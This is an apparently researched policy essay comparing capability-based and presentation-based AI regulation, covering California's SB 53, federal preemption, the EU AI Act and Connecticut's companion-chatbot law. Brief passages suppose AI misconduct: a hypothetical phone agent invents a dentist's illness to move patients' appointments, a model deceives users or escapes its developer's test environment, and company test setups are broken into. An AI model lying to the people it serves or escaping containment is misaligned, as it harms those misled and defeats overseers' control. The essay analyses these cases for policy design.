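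SB 53 is also open to challenge because it makes developers explain how they judge catastrophic risk. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech, because this forced them to take positions on contested issues. A developer could make the same argument. California could answer that a safety plan describes the company's own precautions, as a factory's does, and that testing a model for hacking ability is less political than defining hate speech. California's argument seems better, but it is stronger for facts, such as which tests a company ran, than for a company's opinion of how dangerous its model is. Requiring confidential reports to the state is probably easier to defend than requiring published ones.

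Developers might go further and say that the model itself is speech. xAI argued this in its suit against Colorado's AI Act, according to LexisNexis (2026). A court that agreed could apply free-speech review even to a duty to change how a model behaves, so capability-based rules aren't immune from these challenges.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. A president can't cancel a state's laws by executive order, but he can tell agencies to look for other ways to block or discourage them. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and directed agencies to withhold some funding from states that regulate AI (Alston & Bird, 2026).

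The order has had limited effect. By June 2026 the Commerce Department was late with its review of state laws, which held up a possible FCC disclosure standard. The FTC had also not issued a promised policy statement. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, still credits the task force with a first win in April, after the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado. That law mainly concerns discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so the case offers little guidance on how courts would treat chatbot notices or compute thresholds.

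Proposals for a federal statute have been more favorable to presentation-based rules. The December order told officials to leave child-safety laws out of the preemption they proposed to Congress, though it didn't stop the task force from suing over them. The White House published its proposal in March 2026. It would let states keep laws on child safety, fraud prevention, zoning and government procurement, according to *ai preemption*, an anonymous online tracker. Most companion chatbot laws could qualify for the child-safety exception, at least for their rules on minors, and some impersonation laws could qualify for the fraud exception. Election deepfake laws don't fit either exception very well.

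A bipartisan House draft bill released in June was aimed more directly at capability-based rules. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would most obviously have affected the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Whether blocking those laws would have been a loss depends on how strict the federal duties would have been.

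Congress appears to have passed neither proposal. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January, when unfinished bills lapse. They may ask for stronger federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws, but President Trump can veto what they pass. So state laws of both kinds will probably stay in force for now, unless a court blocks them.

### Are presentation-based rules easier to pass?

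People often suggest that legislatures prefer presentation-based rules because voters can see the harm. A parent can read the messages a chatbot sends their child, but few people will ever see a model fail a biology test. The number of laws fits this view. Twelve states had chatbot laws by September 2026, and more than half the states had laws on election deepfakes by the end of 2025. Only California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws based on compute.

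Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025) tracks more than 160 state AI laws, but that total includes subjects such as health care and government use, so it can't settle the comparison. The count of 12 to three has other explanations. A chatbot notice costs a company very little, while a frontier law affects a few rich companies that can afford to fight it. One state's frontier law may be enough for everyone, because people in Ohio can read a safety framework published in California. States also have more reason to pass chatbot laws, since they all have children who use chatbots and few have a frontier developer.

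Having visible victims probably helps a rule win support, since the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths gave legislators names and transcripts to cite. The 2027 legislative sessions will be a fairer test, because supporters of capability-based rules can now point to victims too, including Hugging Face and the other companies that were broken into.

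## Can one legal system use both kinds of trigger without leaving gaps?

A legislature can regulate AI both by how it presents itself and by what it can do. The EU bases some duties on how finished products present themselves and others on what the models inside them can do. Connecticut considered a single rule that depended on both. Other proposals add a trigger that depends on neither, such as how much a company spends on AI. Each approach covers some cases that the others miss, but there can still be harms that nobody had a duty to prevent.

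### How the EU divides duties between model and system

The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system. A model is roughly what comes out of training. It becomes a system when somebody adds what people need to use it, such as a chat window, a voice and instructions about how to behave. Article 50's duties to disclose and mark apply to systems, while the duties on systemic risk apply to models. A company that makes both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, has both sets of duties. If a firm builds a product on another company's model, the firm has the duties for the system and the other company has those for the model.

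The best argument for this division is that each duty falls on the company that can carry it out. A firm with three employees can't find out whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the model's developer doesn't know what name, voice and script the firm will choose. The main weakness is that harm can come from combining a capable model, a trusted voice and a phone line, and neither company has to examine the combination as a whole.

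The rules on marking connect the two sets of duties. Marking by model developers is generally voluntary, but a firm may rely on a watermark the model's developer built in if the firm can show that it meets the legal requirements. For models with systemic risk, the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines add that marking may, "where appropriate," be part of the developer's existing duty to reduce those risks.

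That reading would let the Commission use a duty triggered by capability to achieve a goal related to how AI presents itself. It makes practical sense because one developer could mark the output of thousands of products at once. But the guidelines aren't binding, and a developer could argue that marking isn't appropriate for its model. Developers below the compute threshold are generally only encouraged to mark output.

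### A phone agent on a licensed model

Suppose a small firm in Lyon licenses a frontier model above the EU's compute threshold. It gives the model a warm voice and the name Nora, and sells it as an agent that makes phone calls. A dental practice buys Nora to call patients and move their appointments.

The firm is Nora's provider because it sells the system under its own name, so it must make sure Nora tells people it is an AI. The Commission expects a spoken statement at the start of the call, and doesn't consider a distinctive tone enough on its own. Nora also has to say it is calling for the dental practice. The duty applies to each new person, so if a patient hands the phone to her husband, Nora should tell him too. It should also identify itself to the practice's staff at key steps, such as when it asks them to approve a change.

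The firm must mark Nora's speech so that software can recognize it as AI-made. The guidelines allow an exception for live content if nobody records it, marking isn't technically feasible, and the listener knows that it is AI. A voicemail wouldn't qualify, because the phone company stores it. Nora's clicks in the practice's online calendar don't need a mark, since they aren't content for people to see or hear.

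The dental practice is the deployer because it decides what to use Nora for, even though it has no technical control over the software. It must label any deepfake it makes with Nora. Under the Commission's broad reading, even an invented voice might count as a deepfake if it sounds like a real person. Nora's opening sentence would probably serve as the label. A private customer who has Nora call a plumber about a leaking tap has no deployer duties, though the firm still has its own.

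The model's developer must test it, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The firm would take on those duties only if it modified the model using more than a third of the original training compute, and writing a persona uses almost none. So nobody has to test Nora as a finished product unless its use is "high-risk" under the AI Act. Some uses in hiring and education are high-risk, but arranging dental appointments probably isn't.

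| Duty | Who has it | Where nobody has it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | The firm | Nobody has to tell patients whose model Nora uses |
| Mark | The firm, perhaps using the developer's watermark | Live speech, if marking isn't feasible and nobody records the call |
| Label a deepfake | The dental practice | Private customers using Nora for their own errands |
| Test | The developer, for systemic risks in the model | Nora as a whole, with its voice, phone line and calendar |
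| Report | The developer, for serious incidents involving its model | Harm that only the firm or the practice knows about |

The last gap also weakens the developer's own duty to report. Bommasani and colleagues point out that developers may not know what happens downstream, especially if they release open models. If Nora upsets a patient so badly that the patient stops treatment, the practice may hear about it, but the developer probably won't.

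The Commission's AI Office oversees the model, while a national authority oversees Nora, so a regulator looking into a bad call may have to ask the other for part of the evidence. If the model's developer had also built Nora, the AI Office would supervise both.

In the United States, the FCC's ruling on artificial voices would generally require the patients' consent to the calls. California's SB 53 would apply to the developer if the model was trained using more than 10^26 operations, but it places no duties on the firm or the practice.

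### Connecticut's "capable of" test

Connecticut came close to combining appearance and ability in one rule. As of April 2026, its bill on AI companions covered any AI model that communicates in natural language and simulates human conversation. According to the legislature's research office, OLR (2026), the bill would have barred companies from offering such a companion to a minor if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" any of eight things, including encouraging self-harm, engaging in romantic interaction, and putting validation of the user's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety.

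The strongest argument for this test is that a regulator could apply it before a child is harmed. The company couldn't avoid it by telling the child that the companion is a machine. The test also wouldn't cover a simple program such as ELIZA, which seems human but can't do most of the things on the list.

The words "capable of" cause the trouble because they cover what a chatbot could say, regardless of how often it says it. Almost any modern language model can write a love scene, and filters meant to prevent this sometimes fail. Every AI company knows this, so a failure is arguably always foreseeable. The bill excused a company that had reasonably determined that the user was an adult, but it had no similar defense for a company that had installed good filters.

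Testing wouldn't have solved the company's problem, because it could show that failures are rare but not that the chatbot is incapable of them. Even 3,000 clean test conversations wouldn't quite rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, a service with 100,000 daily conversations with minors would produce about 100 bad ones a day.

The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) therefore warned that the rule might in effect ban chatbots for minors. It noted that California's governor vetoed a bill with similar prohibitions in 2025 for that reason, even though that bill defined companions more narrowly.

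Connecticut dropped the test before the bill became law on May 27. Some later accounts, including the September comparison by Tobey and colleagues, describe it as part of the law, but the enacted text, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), doesn't include it. The final definition is also narrower, covering only chatbots that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship, with exceptions for many business, educational and single-purpose tools.

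Connecticut's final law, which takes effect for companions in January 2027, allows an operator to offer a companion to a minor if it has measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent listed conduct. The list still includes encouraging self-harm and romantic interaction. It also covers manipulative techniques intended to extend the conversation, such as excessive praise or pretending to feel abandoned when the child wants to leave. Because of the words "excessive" and "intended," a homework assistant that once says "I'm proud of you" should be safe in Connecticut, whatever its legal position in New York.

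A company can show compliance with this version by keeping a record of its tests for each listed kind of conduct, the failures it found and fixed, and how its safeguards compare with those of its competitors. The attorney general, who alone can enforce these provisions, could dispute the comparison but wouldn't win just by finding one bad reply.

But the new test depends on standards that hardly exist yet. *SB 5 in Five*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that the law doesn't define "inappropriate emotional dependence," one of the things a company must prevent. Without a definition, it is hard to say what the industry's standard for preventing it is. If most companies do very little, a court might also conclude that very little is enough.

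The EU's ban on nudification tools combines tests of ability and safeguards more successfully than Connecticut does. For general image tools, the ban covers only "reproducible" results, so a single odd output doesn't count. It also requires "adequate" safeguards, so the industry can't set its own standard. Connecticut could have adopted both provisions.

A legislature can also use several triggers side by side without combining them, as the rest of Connecticut's law does. Its protections for whistleblowers at AI companies depend on a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and some apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Its duty to add origin data to AI-made content applies only to systems with more than a million monthly users. None of these provisions helps decide whether a companion is safe for children.

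### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would make the company the trigger. Their sample statute covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. They describe possible requirements for such companies, ranging from public disclosure to oversight as strict as a nuclear plant's, but don't say which should apply.

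Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier AI developer is more like a bank than a drugmaker. It makes sense to approve drugs one at a time because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Regulators supervise the whole bank because a failure in one part of it can make its products elsewhere risky overnight. Similarly, if a frontier developer fails to protect a valuable training method, a foreign government could steal the method and build its own powerful model, and no test of the developer's models would reveal the problem.

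The break-ins at Hugging Face and other companies a year later fit this argument well. They depended on what the models could do and on how companies had isolated and monitored their tests. A company-based law could cover those practices whether or not the company meant to release the model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also think models are becoming too hard to define. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, it isn't obvious whether the lost computation counts toward a threshold. Two states with the same threshold could decide this differently, so the law might cover a model in one state but not the other. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball adds that some developers are working on models that keep learning after release, which would leave regulators without a fixed model to measure.

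A trigger based directly on dangerous abilities would have a different drawback, because a developer could avoid the law by not looking for them. A spending trigger avoids this problem, since a company gains nothing by remaining ignorant. Under a company-based law, regulators could require regular reports on any major new ability without first deciding what counts as a new model.

The obvious way to evade a spending trigger is to split one company into several. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic in banking and labor law, and that so few companies are at the frontier that a sham split would be easy to spot. Connecticut's revenue test already combines the revenue of companies under common control.

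Bommasani and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that such triggers could cover large companies in other industries that are only exploring AI. A revenue test alone would have this problem, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid it by also having a compute threshold. It is less of a problem for Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, which counts only spending on AI development.

The more serious weakness is that dangerous abilities may spread to small companies. A firm that adapts somebody else's open-weight model can get close to the frontier for far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that "we do not have any very good answer" for risky models behind the frontier. Their trigger would therefore work best alongside a compute threshold, so that the law also covers a small developer with a very large model. They accept a version of this: training one model above the threshold brings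 the whole company under the law.

### Regulating the use or the number of users

Wang and colleagues would start from what people do with AI. The same model can write a children's story, draft a contract or check computer code, and the risks of these uses have little in common. A model-level rule that covers all these uses can only deal with what they share, mostly technical facts such as size and compute. They describe the result as broad but shallow.

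Under this approach, regulators would look at the whole "risk chain" for a use, meaning everyone and everything that contributes to a harm or could stop it. Its main advantage is that it can lead regulators to the banks and DNA suppliers that a trigger based on the AI itself would miss.

The first of Ball and Ramakrishnan's two good objections is cost. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affects decisions about jobs, loans and other services. As they read it, an employer that posted a job on social media might have needed both, because the site's algorithm affects who sees the post. The bill exempted some small firms from these duties, but it would still have covered many harmless uses.

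They also object that some risks begin before anyone uses the model. If training produces a model that deceives people, its users probably can't detect the problem and may be its victims. Rules on use therefore work better against fraud or unfair hiring than against a model that escapes its developer's test environment.

A law can also use reach as a trigger, usually measured by the number of users. Connecticut does this in its rules on data about the origin of AI content, and China requires a further safety assessment once a companion service reaches a certain size. The best argument for such a trigger is that a small fault does more damage in a product that millions of people use. The threshold is also easy to apply because companies already count their users.

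Counting users can miss services that have few users but do a lot of harm. A small nudification site, for example, can humiliate an entire school. A user count can also leave out people the AI affects who aren't customers. The firm behind Nora might have only 500 dental practices as customers, but if each uses Nora to call 2,000 patients, Nora will have spoken to a million people. For phone agents, a law should count the people they call. Users of open-weight models are harder to count, because a developer can track downloads but not how many people use each copy.

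### Open-weight models that people modify after release

Layering works only if people use the same model that the developer tested, but anyone can change an open-weight model. In the EU, nobody takes on a model provider's duties for the new version unless the changes are very large.

Toh and Jain argue that existing thresholds guide what developers do as models become more capable, but offer little guidance on who may obtain those abilities. They propose using the same thresholds and tests to set tiers of access, so that fewer people can get the most dangerous abilities. Developers presumably couldn't publish the parameters of a model in a restricted tier, since they can't control access to a file that anyone can copy.

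Ansari reports an objection from a researcher named Gomes, who argues that restricting open-weight models without also governing hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. If European and American developers stopped publishing their best models, users could download others from a country that hadn't adopted the tiers. Researchers and small firms would meanwhile lose models they use for good purposes.

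This objection is strong against restricting ordinary models, which have many close substitutes. It is weaker for the first model with a particular dangerous ability, because nobody can get that ability elsewhere yet. Restricting that model for even six months would give hospitals and utilities time to prepare. Ball and Ramakrishnan also favor heavy investment in defending critical infrastructure if dangerous abilities spread widely. They doubt that laws against possessing powerful models would work without close international cooperation, and they worry about the effect of such laws on personal liberty.

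### Abilities that tools add later

A product can also become more capable without any change to its model. If the firm gives Nora a web browser, a payment card and a memory of every call, the developer's tests will be partly out of date. A firm could also run dozens of small models, each below every threshold, together, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume such a group is safer than one large model.

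Ansari proposes regulating AI while it is running as well as when developers train it. He examined 20 methods for monitoring what a model does, verifying facts such as which model a company is using, and enforcing limits on the model. Major providers already sell or use the basic technology for 15 of them. These ratings are mostly one person's judgment, though a second reviewer checked seven of the 20, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two.

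Ansari acknowledges the main objection, that these methods depend on the company's cooperation. None of them is adequate against a state with strong technical skills, and anyone who can retrain a model can remove its built-in controls. The methods are therefore most useful for commercial services such as Nora and least useful for a stolen or downloaded model.

Checking how people use a model also raises privacy problems, because it can mean reading what they say to it, whereas checking a training run reveals little about any individual. For Nora, it might mean monitoring calls about patients' medical treatment. A less intrusive rule would require the firm to test Nora again whenever it gives Nora a tool for spending money or contacting new people. That would catch many of the important changes without anyone listening to the calls.

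### Conduct between the provider and the deployer

Suppose Nora starts falsely telling patients that the dentist is ill because this makes them more willing to move their appointments. Nobody asked it to lie. The practice only told it to fill empty slots, the firm only wrote its script, and the developer tested the model for far more serious dangers. Nora disclosed at the start of each call that it was an AI, so Article 50 does not cover the lie.

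The practice could still be liable under EU consumer law, which prohibits businesses from misleading their customers. But a patient would first have to discover the lie, and the practice may be the least able of the three to fix Nora.

Ansari summarizes a proposal by Williams and colleagues, who studied companies that adapt other developers' models. They would start with voluntary guidance for those companies and duties on the original developers. A developer could, for example, make its customers promise to test their agents and report problems. Governments would regulate the adapting companies directly only later, which would spare thousands of small firms from rules written for frontier developers.

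The objection is that the original developer may not know enough to make this work. It sees requests to its model but may not see the practice's calendar, in which case it can't tell that the dentist is well. It also earns money from the firm, so it has little reason to look closely. Voluntary guidance depends on the same small firm, which may never have thought of the problem.

A few duties placed directly on the firm would be better. The law could require the firm to test Nora for false statements before selling it, give customers a way to report bad calls, and pass serious reports to both the developer and the regulator. A small company could manage that, since it wouldn't have to test whether the AI could help make biological weapons or publish a long safety plan.

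A legislature has to draft such a division carefully, as Connecticut's companion law shows. The law exempts anyone who supplies a model or system to another person or company, to the extent that the supplier doesn't "solely determine" how it will be used. This sensibly protects a developer that only licenses its model. But a companion service that lets users design their own characters might argue that it doesn't solely determine the use, because its users help decide it. A court would probably reject that argument, since accepting it would exempt many of the services the law was meant to cover. The legislature could settle this by stating that the exemption never applies to the company that offers the chatbot to the public.
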